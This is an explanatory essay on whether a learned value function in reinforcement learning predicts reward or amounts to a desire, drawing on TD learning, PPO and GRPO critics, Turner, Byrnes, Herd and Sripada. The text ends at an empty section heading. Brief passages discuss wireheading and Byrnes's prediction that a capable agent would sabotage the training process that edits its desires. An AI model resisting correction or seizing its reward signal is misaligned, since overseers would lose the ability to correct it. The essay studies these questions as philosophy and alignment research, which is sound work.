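# Whether a learned value function values reward or only predicts it

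## Value functions, beliefs and desires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act in an environment from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step, the training process receives a reward and adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. For example, a game-playing agent can use a value function to score a position long before the game ends.

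Researchers disagree about whether a learned value function's output is a belief or a desire. It may be a belief that reward is coming, which would motivate the agent no more than a weather forecast does. It may instead be a desire, close to what people mean when they say they want to be somewhere, and that desire could be for something other than reward.

### The quantities

Reward is the number that the training process receives at each step. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1:

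G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours the quicker of two routes to the same reward. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to select actions. It assigns each state of the environment an action, or a probability for each possible action. The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. V ranks states, but Murphy points out that it is not clear how to get a policy from V alone, because the agent would also have to know which state each action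 leads to. With Q, the agent can simply take the action with the highest value, called the greedy choice.

Defined this way, V and Q are mathematical facts about a policy and an environment, whether or not anyone has computed them. The agent has only a learned approximation, the value estimate, and only this estimate could be a belief or a desire.

One way to learn it is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate some way towards the total. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, it computes the TD error,

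δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. It then moves the old estimate by a fraction η (the learning rate) of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ.

Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, explains temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weather example. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday at 60%. The forecaster can already lower Monday's estimate on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday. The example goes back to Sutton, whose 1988 paper *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* presented TD learning as a general method of prediction. Sutton traced the method's earliest well-known use to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which corrected its evaluation of one position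 by its evaluation of the next. So both readings of the number, as a forecast and as an evaluation, date from the method's early history.

### A tone, a wait and some food

Suppose a tone sounds, a short wait follows, and then food arrives. The food counts as a reward of 1 and ends the trial. The tone and the wait are the two states, and both value estimates start at 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

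On the first trial, the step from tone to wait brings no reward and the estimate for the wait is still 0, so the TD error is 0 and the estimate for the tone stays at 0. When the food comes, the TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the wait rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to wait again brings no reward, but the estimate for the wait is now 0.5, so the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the estimate for the tone rises by half of that, to 0.225.

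| Trial | TD error, tone to wait | Tone afterwards | TD error, wait to food | Wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The limits are the true value function, which is 1 for the wait and 0.9 for the tone, one step further from the food. The figures above them are estimates that converge on these values. On the second trial, the tone's estimate rose before the food arrived because the learner corrected it using its estimate for the wait. A Monte Carlo learner would have set the tone's estimate to 0.45 at the end of the first trial, halfway to the return of 0.9 that followed the tone.

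In this setup the food arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has a value estimate but nothing to decide. If the agent can instead stay or leave when the tone sounds, and leaving forfeits the food, Q(tone, stay) approaches 0.9 while Q(tone, leave) remains at 0, and a greedy agent stays. The 0.9 is defined as before and learned in much the same way, but it now determines what the agent does.

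Some systems separate choosing actions from estimating value. The actor is the policy, which has its own adjustable parameters, and the critic produces the value estimate. In a common arrangement, the actor picks an action without consulting the critic, and training then makes that action more probable if things went better than the critic's estimate. For example, take the estimates after trial 3 and suppose that the actor stays at the tone. This leads from a state valued at 0.45 to one valued at 0.875, so the TD error is 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45, or about 0.34, and staying becomes more likely next time. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, use "actor" and "critic" more broadly, for whatever in an agent does the improving and the evaluating. In their sense, even an agent that learns only Q has an actor, which is the rule of choosing the action with the highest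 Q-value. In the narrower and more usual sense, a critic exists only alongside a separate actor.

### The word "value"

The word "value" has added to the confusion. In ordinary speech, a person's values are what they hold dear, perhaps after some reflection. V is different because it depends on the policy. If the policy is always to leave at the tone, the tone has a value of 0, even though the food is as good as ever. V can also be high for things nobody would care about for their own sake. In Haas's example, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

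Even careful writers mix different senses of "value". Murphy says the agent uses the reward function "to measure the value of performing an action", then introduces the separate value function later in the same sentence. Haas describes reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a state, which would settle much of the dispute if taken literally.

Others deliberately equate the two senses. Sotala, seeking a definition of human values that a machine could learn, proposed in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that they are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, in the reinforcement-learning sense. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that equating values with either reward or Q leaves something out. The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Her choices and feelings are secular,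 but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?". Aronowitz argues that some of what Masha cares about survives in how she divides up the possibilities, before any number is assigned to them. The argument concerns humans and other animals with limited computing power, and Aronowitz does not extend it to ideal agents, but it is still a good reason not to infer an agent's values directly from its value function.

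### Belief and desire

Philosophers commonly divide mental attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* does. They usually distinguish the two by direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move the agent to change the world to match them. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but a mismatch between the detective's list and the basket is a mistake in the list, while a mismatch between the shopper's list and the basket is a mistake in the shopping.

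The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) finds little sign of a consensus on what "direction of fit" literally means. Some philosophers take it to concern whether a mental state ought to conform to the world or the world to the mental state. On Michael Smith's causal reading, as summarised in *A State of Besire* (2021), a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist.

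Smith's test can be applied to the tone. If the food stops after the estimates have settled at 0.9 for the tone and 1 for the wait, the estimate for the wait drops to 0.5 on the first trial without food. On the next trial it drops to 0.25 and the estimate for the tone drops to 0.675, and both keep falling towards 0. If the estimate for the tone amounts to the claim that reward follows the tone, it weakens in response to contrary evidence, as a belief should.

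But that takes for granted what the estimate is about. If it is a desire, it is presumably a desire for the tone to sound, so it ought to survive the perception of silence. It does, because in this simple setup TD learning changes a state's estimate only when the agent passes through that state, so a day without tones leaves the tone at 0.9. However, a conditional belief that food follows if the tone sounds would survive the silence equally well. The trials without food don't count against a desire either, since people stop wanting to grind beans once they learn that no coffee will come of it. The test therefore cannot distinguish a belief about what the tone leads to from a desire for the tone as a means.

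*Direction of Fit*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes a robot built to shake hands. The robot stores an expectation of how a handshake goes, and one parameter sets how much that expectation adapts to the actual handshake. A high setting makes the robot's grip limp, while a low setting makes it force the other person's hand to match the expectation. The same stored expectation is more like a belief or more like a desire depending only on how the robot uses it. TD learning by itself closes the gap between estimate and world only by changing the estimate. Only the part of the agent that selects actions could close it by changing the world.

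The same post allows that an instrumental goal can be a belief that reaching it will serve some further desire, and can also function as a desired state in its own right. Philosophers call states with both directions of fit "besires" and dispute whether any exist. A value estimate that drives action would be a natural candidate.

This leads to the functional view of the mind, on which a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what produces it and what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one version for desire to David Lewis: a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles people associate with desiring, such as disposing its owner to act, to feel pleasure at the prospect and to keep attending to it. Evidence produces beliefs, and beliefs steer action only in the service of something the agent wants. The functional view suits the present question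 because one can trace causes and effects in a program without first deciding whether it has any feelings. (Philosophers who tie desire to pleasure, or to consciousness, will not accept that convenience.)

A value estimate seems to form the way a belief does, through prediction error, but its effects vary from one agent to another. In the agent that stays for the food because 0.9 is more than 0, the estimate acts as a desire, and there is no separate list of goals for it to serve. Someone who considers the estimate a belief can reply that the desire lies in the rule of picking the highest number, and that the estimate only supplies information to that rule. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a rule is substantial enough to contain a desire.

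The result also depends on the theory of desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. This theory is hard to apply to an agent that has only a table of Q estimates, because the agent has no separate beliefs about which actions bring about what. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In the example, the food drives learning, so the agent desires the food, and the 0.9 on the tone is not a desire. Haas defends a rival theory, on which attributing either reward or expected value to something is enough for desiring it, partly because Schroeder's theory covers only what a creature wants for its own sake, not what it wants as a means to something else. On Haas's theory, the 0.9 is a desire.

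In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues more broadly that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, as well as representing how things are, and cites as support the finding that dopamine neuron firing approximates the TD error. If this is right about brains, it is more natural to read their value estimates as evaluations. It does not follow that every system that runs the TD equation evaluates anything, since a system that only predicts the weather can run it too.

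### Two questions and four views

The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether the value estimate is a belief or a desire. If it is a desire, the second is whether it is a desire for reward or for the things that reward followed.

The tone example cannot decide the second part, because food and the reward of 1 arrive together on every trial. To pull them apart, imagine a switch that feeds a 1 into the training process without any food. Pressing it would be wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal directly, without bringing about what the signal was meant to track. If the agent wants reward and knows what the switch does, it has a reason to press. If it wants food, it has none. Nothing in its training so far favours one description over the other. (After a few presses TD learning would raise the estimate for the switch as readily as it raised the tone's, so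 the telling moment is the one before the first press.)

In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx raises the same issue about people, objecting to the idea that all human motivation aims at an expected reward signal. If it did, science and love would be only means to setting off the signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button. People treat such behaviour as pathological, and on reflection they can resist it. The alternative in the slides is that reward consists in satisfying goals a person has acquired. Aronowitz notes a relevant formal difference: preferences and utilities attach to outcomes, whereas reward is a number tied to a moment, with very little structure, so a reward of 1 does not identify what earned it.

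There are four views on whether a learned value function values reward or only predicts it. The first is that it only predicts, so its estimate is a belief about future reward, however training uses it. The second is that the value function constitutes the agent's desires, because desiring is ranking situations as better or worse and acting on the ranking. The third is that whether an estimate is a prediction or a desire depends on how it affects action, so the same estimate can play different roles in different agents. The fourth is that only the whole system pursues reward, and neither the value function nor the policy can want anything on its own.

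## The view that a critic only predicts

The case for calling a value estimate a belief is strongest when the system has a separate actor, because the critic then selects no actions. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are the main current example. The model is the actor, each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes is an action, and the text so far is the state. In mathematics training, the model usually receives a single reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic is typically a second network that reads the unfinished text and outputs a number.

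### A forecast fitted to results

Training fits the critic's estimate to results by regression. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The procedure adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared difference between its estimate at each point in a response and the return that followed.

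Suppose that 7 in 10 continuations from some point end in a correct answer. An estimate of 0.7 then minimizes the average squared error. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 give equal error, so the procedure is not biased towards high estimates. If the model next writes a mistaken line, after which only 1 continuation in 10 succeeds, the same loss pulls the estimate down to 0.1, however desirable a correct answer would be. If the actor is incompetent, an accurate critic outputs low estimates everywhere, and regression does not raise them.

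Researchers also assess critics as they would forecasters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested how well a critic's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. On finished answers from a well-trained actor, a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one 96% of the time. The figure was about as high after 256 tokens, largely because the critic could recognise hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, ranking accuracy started near chance and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens, as more of the reasoning became visible. The estimates were imperfectly calibrated, which is a fault forecasts can have. They were not quite probabilities, since the best cut-off between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across nine saved versions of the critic.

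Critics fail by being inaccurate. Li, Yan and colleagues paused a model partway through its answers, sampled many continuations from each point and counted how often they succeeded. The success rate often jumped or dropped sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's estimate hardly changed. This is partly because training uses the final result as the target at every token, which penalises any variation within a response. Fitting the critic at only a few widely spaced points cut its error by between 11% and 36%, depending on how far through the answer they measured it. *Start Classifying* (2026) switches the critic's fitting method from regression to classification and leaves the actor's objective unchanged.

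It is hard to describe a desire as failing in this way. If a student does badly on the first page of an exam, wanting to pass as much as before is not an error, but still putting the chance of passing at 90% probably is. The same regression can also be used to forecast signals that an agent never pursues.

### What subtracting the estimate does

A critic does affect learning, so its defenders need an account of how. The simplest use of a value estimate is as a baseline. The actor's parameters move in a direction that makes the chosen action a more probable, by an amount proportional to the return G minus a baseline b(s):

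update = (G − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the actor chooses a in state s, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in parameter space that increases the quantity after it fastest. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Averaged over the actor's own choices, its contribution is

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The second holds because the action probabilities sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The expected update is therefore the same for every baseline.

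The tone example shows how little the baseline's content matters. Suppose the actor is equally likely to stay or leave, and the return is 0.9 for staying and 0 for leaving. A single parameter controls the actor, and raising it makes staying more likely. ∇log π is then 0.5 for staying and −0.5 for leaving.

| Baseline for the tone | Update after staying | Update after leaving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
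| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.45 (the true value) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 100 | −49.55 | 50 | 0.225 |

With the true value as the baseline, every sample pushes the actor towards staying by the same amount, 0.225. If the critic instead estimates the tone's value at 100, the pushes vary widely between samples, but their average is still 0.225. If the estimate were a desire that the actor was learning to satisfy, overestimating the tone's value more than two hundredfold should change what the actor learns to pursue, but it doesn't change the average push.

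A baseline can change which action a learner settles on, even if it leaves the updates unchanged on average. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran a learner that chose repeatedly among three options paying 1, 0.7 and 0. With the baseline that minimised the noise in the updates, some runs settled permanently on the option paying 0.7, whereas every run found the best option with a higher, noisier baseline or with the value function. A low baseline makes almost any action more probable once the learner has tried it, so a learner that happens to make mediocre choices early can keep making them. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved that for the same family of algorithms (natural policy gradient), the value baseline ensures convergence to the best policy by making updates less aggressive, and that reduced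 variance cannot explain its benefit there.

So a baseline can determine where learning ends up, even though it does not change the expected gradient. But this is no reason to call the baseline a desire. The three-option problem has only one state, so its baseline does not rank any situation above another, and it affects the outcome much as a learning rate does.

### Training without a critic

Li, Li and colleagues note that developers usually discard the critic once training ends. The actor still chooses actions exactly as before. If the critic held the agent's desires, deleting it should change the agent's behaviour.

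Many language models are trained without a critic. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) This average serves the same purpose as a critic's prediction, and nobody would take it for something the model values.

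*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that critic-free training became the norm in open-source work after GRPO was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. RLOO and DAPO also train without a critic. Users of critic-free training cited lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of value estimates. The memory saving is large because the critic is typically a full-sized language model itself, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

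Critics have since come back into partial use. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), for example, proposes critics that generate text, and reports that methods with a value model need fewer samples. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. In one comparison, PPO matched GRPO's score with about a quarter of the computing time. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time.

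One would expect this of a forecasting aid, which is worth using when samples are scarce but loses its advantage when they are plentiful. The survey also found that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance, and that nobody had yet explored training a language model's policy directly through its critic, as some robotics methods do.

In some systems, the actor and critic share most of a network. Discarding the critic then removes only its output layer, and the actor keeps whatever the shared layers learned about future reward. The deletion argument applies to the critic's estimate, but it does not rule out that the actor uses similar information.

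### Turner's claim about reward

The alignment researcher Alex Turner supports this view with a broader argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward shapes an agent's computations but does not thereby make the agent value reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened computations aimed at doing so.

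Turner anticipates the reply that training selects for agents that get high reward. He answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes PPO. Critics in this setting mostly serve as training aids.

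The essay is mainly about trained policies, but its reasoning also applies to critics. The critic represents future reward more clearly than any other part of the system because it is trained to predict it. Its output reaches the actor only as a multiplier on an update. A large multiplier strengthens whatever computations produced the action, and those computations need not refer to reward or to the critic. An agent could therefore have a critic that predicts reward very well without any part of the agent pursuing reward.

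Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher if it chooses actions it expects to be rewarded than if it simply tries to do the task, so training should favour the first kind of policy. If he is right, some advanced actors will estimate reward themselves and act on those estimates. That would be a serious problem for Turner's conclusion about policies, but less of one for the claim about critics, because the actor would be acting on its own estimate rather than the critic's.

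### When the estimate stands in for reward

The baseline argument assumes that the actor's update uses the whole return. Many systems instead bootstrap, as TD learning does, by using the value estimate of a later state in place of rewards they have not yet observed. In a stricter usage, a value estimate is a critic only if it is used for bootstrapping, not merely as a baseline.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the usual way to control how much a system bootstraps. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Their method estimates it by adding up the TD errors from the current step onwards:

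Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus a baseline, so the critic's errors cause no bias. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, so the estimate of reward from the next state onward comes entirely from the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 0.95 as a common choice in practice.

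Suppose that leaving at the tone takes the agent into a corridor where the trial ends with no reward. The critic correctly values the tone at 0.45 and the wait at 1, but it values the corridor at 2 instead of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the actor still stays half the time.

| λ | Credit for staying | Credit for leaving | Average push towards staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.225 |
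| 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.36 | 0.2025 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.35 | −0.225 |

At λ = 0, the actor learns to walk into the empty corridor because the critic overestimates its value. Further visits would correct the estimate in this small example, but a large network may be unable to correct every error of this kind. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because, even with unlimited samples, bias can prevent the algorithm from converging or lead it to a poor policy.

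Experiments by Wei and colleagues show the effect at scale. Larger batches average out noise but leave bias in place, so a method that relies heavily on its critic should do relatively worse as batches grow. GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO in six of seven settings and tied with it in the seventh. Against versions that relied less on the critic, GRPO tied or remained behind in most comparisons. In a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues also compared each method's average update with a precise estimate of the true gradient. GRPO's update was closer to that estimate in direction than the update from any version of PPO they measured.

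This refutes any claim that critics never alter what an actor learns. But it does not by itself show that the estimate is a desire, because a false belief also changes what people do. A traveller with a bad map can end up in the wrong town without wanting to go there. Schulman and colleagues point out that setting λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate. With an accurate critic, the actor's expected update still follows the discounted reward, so the estimate does not give the actor a different goal.

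Comparing the critic to a map understates how close it comes to supplying the reward. The same paper shows that the TD error is equivalent to a modified reward: the original reward plus the discounted value estimate of the state the agent enters, minus the value estimate of the state it leaves. When λ is 1, the added terms cancel over a whole trial, except for the value estimate of the starting state. When λ is below 1, later terms count for less, so the added terms no longer cancel and the actor is trained partly on the critic's estimates. In the example, entering the corridor brings an immediate credit of 1.35, while the correction of −2 on the next step counts for less or not at all.

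Li, Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the only reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, this critic had given lower scores to longer ones. This bias was a modest flaw when the critic only made predictions, but once its raw score became the reward, the model being trained stopped reasoning altogether. They fixed this by correcting the score for length and converting it to pass or fail, after which training matched PPO with real correctness labels.

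A critic in that position sets the target of training, as a reward function does. But by Turner's argument, if reward does not automatically become what the actor values, neither does an estimate that replaces it. The actor that stopped reasoning may have learned only a habit of giving short answers. Saying that such a critic only predicts therefore oversimplifies its role in training, though its output may still not be a desire at run time.

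### Accuracy does not exclude desire

A more basic weakness of the regression argument is its assumption that any state we judge by its accuracy must be a belief. We can also judge the accuracy of an estimate of expected utility, which many theorists would count as a form of desire. Someone choosing between two jobs may estimate how good each would be, revise the estimate after bad news and later find that it was wrong. The estimate can still move them to accept one of the offers.

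De Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) builds a theory of motivation on this combination. It holds that the mind's value representations aim to be accurate about a quantity called basic value and also regulate motivation. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. A person who wants a donut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less. On this theory, the new information corrects an estimate and weakens a desire in one step, without a separate desire behind the estimate.

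If such a mind is possible, fitting an estimate to returns cannot settle whether the estimate values reward or only predicts it. Regression explains how the estimate is produced, so anyone who holds that it is only a belief must also make a claim about how it is used. That claim is easy to make for a PPO critic that its developers delete after training, because nothing uses its output when the model acts. It is harder to make for an agent that chooses actions by their Q estimates. Even when the actor is separate, the actor and critic can in principle favour different outcomes, a possibility that researchers have examined in the video game CoinRun.

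## The view that the value function is what the agent wants

Some agents need their value estimates to choose what to do. One such agent imagines several plans, scores each with its value function and carries out the plan with the highest score. The estimate determines which plan the agent carries out, which is the role a desire usually plays. By contrast, developers can delete the critic of a PPO-trained language model without changing what the model does.

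Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes an agent that learns a model of the world, a model of the reward at each step and a value function. The agent cannot look up what reward a hypothetical situation would bring and can only find out by experience, much as someone may expect to enjoy a film less on a second viewing and then enjoy it more. It therefore has to choose using its own estimates. Byrnes treats those estimates as the agent's desires, and reward as an outside process that edits them.

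Byrnes defines "desire" broadly, as anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette. The desire must be an actual part of the agent's machinery, so it is not enough for an agent to behave as if it wanted something. Byrnes admits that this definition makes it almost a tautology that a brain picks the more desirable plan. If someone says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway", he replies that they must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance.

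If desire is defined so that an agent cannot act against its desires, there are few ways for the view to be wrong. It still includes the substantive claim that the agent's desires are in the value function, and not in the reward signal or the planning procedure.

### One edit

Byrnes pictures the training process as a little demon inside the agent's head. The demon sees how strongly the agent desires a situation and how much reward the situation brings. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon alters the desires to shrink the gap. It doesn't understand the world or the desires it is altering, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as blaming whatever the agent is thinking about at the time.

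For example, suppose the agent's desire for a plan is the sum of the points attached to the concepts in it. A party combines company (6 points) with loud music (4 points), for a total of 10. An evening with a book has 5 points, so the agent goes to the party. The reward is −5, which is 15 below the estimate. The demon's rule subtracts a fifth of that gap, 3 points, from each concept involved.

| Plan | Concepts | Desire before | Desire after |
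|---|---|---|---|
| Party | company, loud music | 10 | 4 |
| Dinner with a friend | company | 6 | 3 |
| Evening with a book | reading | 5 | 5 |

Next time the agent stays at home with the book. It will also turn down dinner with a friend, even though no dinner ever went badly, because the edit lowered the value of the concept of company as well as that of the music. More experience could correct this, but Byrnes doubts that such corrections ever produce a consistent set of desires. The agent may find the same course of action attractive when it thinks about it in one way and unattractive when it thinks about it in another.

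The arithmetic is ordinary error correction, so someone who regards value estimates as beliefs can describe the episode as a forecaster learning that parties are worse than expected. But Byrnes's view is more than a relabelling, because he also considers how an agent would feel about the edits themselves. He would not mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if some process in his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. People object in advance to losing certain desires, but they do not normally object to having a forecast corrected by evidence. Since an agent is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps them, Byrnes expects a capable planner that knows about the demon to sabotage it by default, unless the planner has come to endorse the editing. He argues for this prediction but reports no experiment that tests it.

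Byrnes gives a more complicated account of brains. Various brain areas learn to predict specific consequences of a plan, such as whether it will end in a large meal. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these predictions into an overall judgment of how desirable the plan is, with weights that depend on the state of the body. The prospect of a large meal counts for the plan when the person is hungry and against it when the person is full. On this account, the learned prediction that the plan ends in a large meal looks like a plain belief, and the wanting seems to come from the weighting. So the simple version of his view, which identifies desires with a single learned estimate, does not neatly fit the brains that inspired it.

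### Human values as value estimates

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the dopamine system, applies a similar idea to people in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. He proposes that human "values" may be almost exactly values in the reinforcement learning sense, except that they attach to more abstract concepts than current AI systems use. Someone who values freedom would then have a critic that responds to the concept of freedom, and a programmer's critic would respond in the same way to the subgoal of writing one function of a larger program. Herd says that the best evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions, and that he is extrapolating from it to abstract human values.

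Herd sees a practical advantage in this. If one component governed what a system pursued, developers could have the system think about human flourishing and raise the value the critic assigns to the concepts active at that moment. They would still have to work out what those concepts meant inside the system, and the values might shift later.

One problem with a critic that responds to the thought of freedom is that a person could get the response by daydreaming. Herd answers that the critic can learn to discount imagination, because someone who spends the afternoon picturing a meal is still hungry in the evening. A commenter on the post doubted this and thought such an open-ended critic would be too easy to short-circuit unless basic survival needs anchored it.

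Sotala defines human values as concepts that encode the brain's value function. This definition differs from Herd's in two respects. First, Sotala separates instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which people keep even after the link to that reward is gone. TD learning doesn't obviously account for intrinsic values. In the tone example, the estimate fell towards 0 once the food stopped, and the same would have happened to any concept in the tone's place. If people do have values that outlast their rewards, either the brain stops updating some of its estimates or those values are more than estimates of future reward.

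Second, Sotala ties values mainly to liking, meaning the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries. Wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and Sotala suspects that wanting without liking is closer to an unwelcome compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Under Byrnes's definition, the compulsion is a desire like any other. Both equate a person's values or desires with the value function, but they would disagree about what some people value or desire.

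### The heroin objection

Another commenter on Herd's post raised the case of heroin, which would greatly excite a person's reward system, yet it is wrong to say that the person prefers it. The commenter argued that the person's aversion to heroin is in the actor, which learned it over a lifetime of training by the critic. Anyone who examined only the reward circuitry would conclude that heroin was highly desirable and would miss what the person values.

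Herd replied that much of the aversion is also in the critic. When people think ahead to withdrawal and to stealing for the next dose, the critic assigns these a very negative value, which outweighs the high. If they don't think of the consequences, the decision depends on the critic's prediction that heroin will be wonderful. He agreed that habits can run without the critic, but maintained that the critic trained those habits and directly controls the decision whenever a person evaluates a predicted outcome before acting.

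Part of the objection depends on treating reward and value as the same thing. Suppose that a dose of heroin brings a reward of 10 today and −3 on each of the next ten days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the return is 10 − 28.4 = −18.4, so an accurate critic would give taking heroin a negative value despite the large initial reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is about 7, and the value would be positive. Also, a person who has never taken heroin has not yet had the experience that would raise the estimate. In Byrnes's terms, heroin would edit their desires but has not done so. The case therefore counts against inferring preferences from the reward that something would produce, and much less against inferring them from the person's current value estimate.

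Addiction is harder for the view to explain. An addict may have a high value estimate for the drug and act on that estimate, yet wish not to want the drug. Sotala suggests that this wish could be a negative feeling about the concept of being a drug user, but concedes that his framework does not fully explain why people act against such higher-order desires. Byrnes would say that the drug was more desirable on balance at that moment. That may be true, but the addict also regards one of the two desires as foreign to them, and a single score for each option cannot represent that.

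### Sripada's valuationism

The philosopher Chandra Sripada calls the general picture valuationism and sets it out in a 2025 article, *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*. According to the abstract of his talk *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, every time an agent acts, it acts on value representations. These are, roughly, single quantities without conceptual content that represent how good or bad each available response is. Sripada wants valuationism to replace the belief/desire model, which he considers superficial, so he would not simply classify value representations as desires.

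In the slides for *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes value representations as predictions of future cumulative reward. Unlike Byrnes, he holds that the reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. In one example, an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. Sripada argues that this agent can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently over cheese.

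On Byrnes's account, if an agent's value function currently gives grapes 6 points and cheese 5, the agent wants grapes more and picks them for that reason, whatever reward follows. Sripada would answer that if the estimate is inaccurate, the agent is not acting knowingly, because he defines acting knowingly as acting with an accurate value function. Both accept that value estimates drive action, but they disagree about estimates that don't match the reward that follows. Sripada considers such an estimate a mistake, while Byrnes considers it what the agent wants until something changes it.

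*Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract on how memory alters intentions, objects that valuationism leaves too little room for commitments. Someone who has settled on a particular job tends not to consider the alternatives, so they drop out before the mind computes their value. A filter that worked by value alone could not do this, because the person might value an excluded job highly if it came up. If this is right, the value function is at most part of what guides a person's choices, even if value alone decides among the options that remain.

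### Is the estimate normative or predictive?

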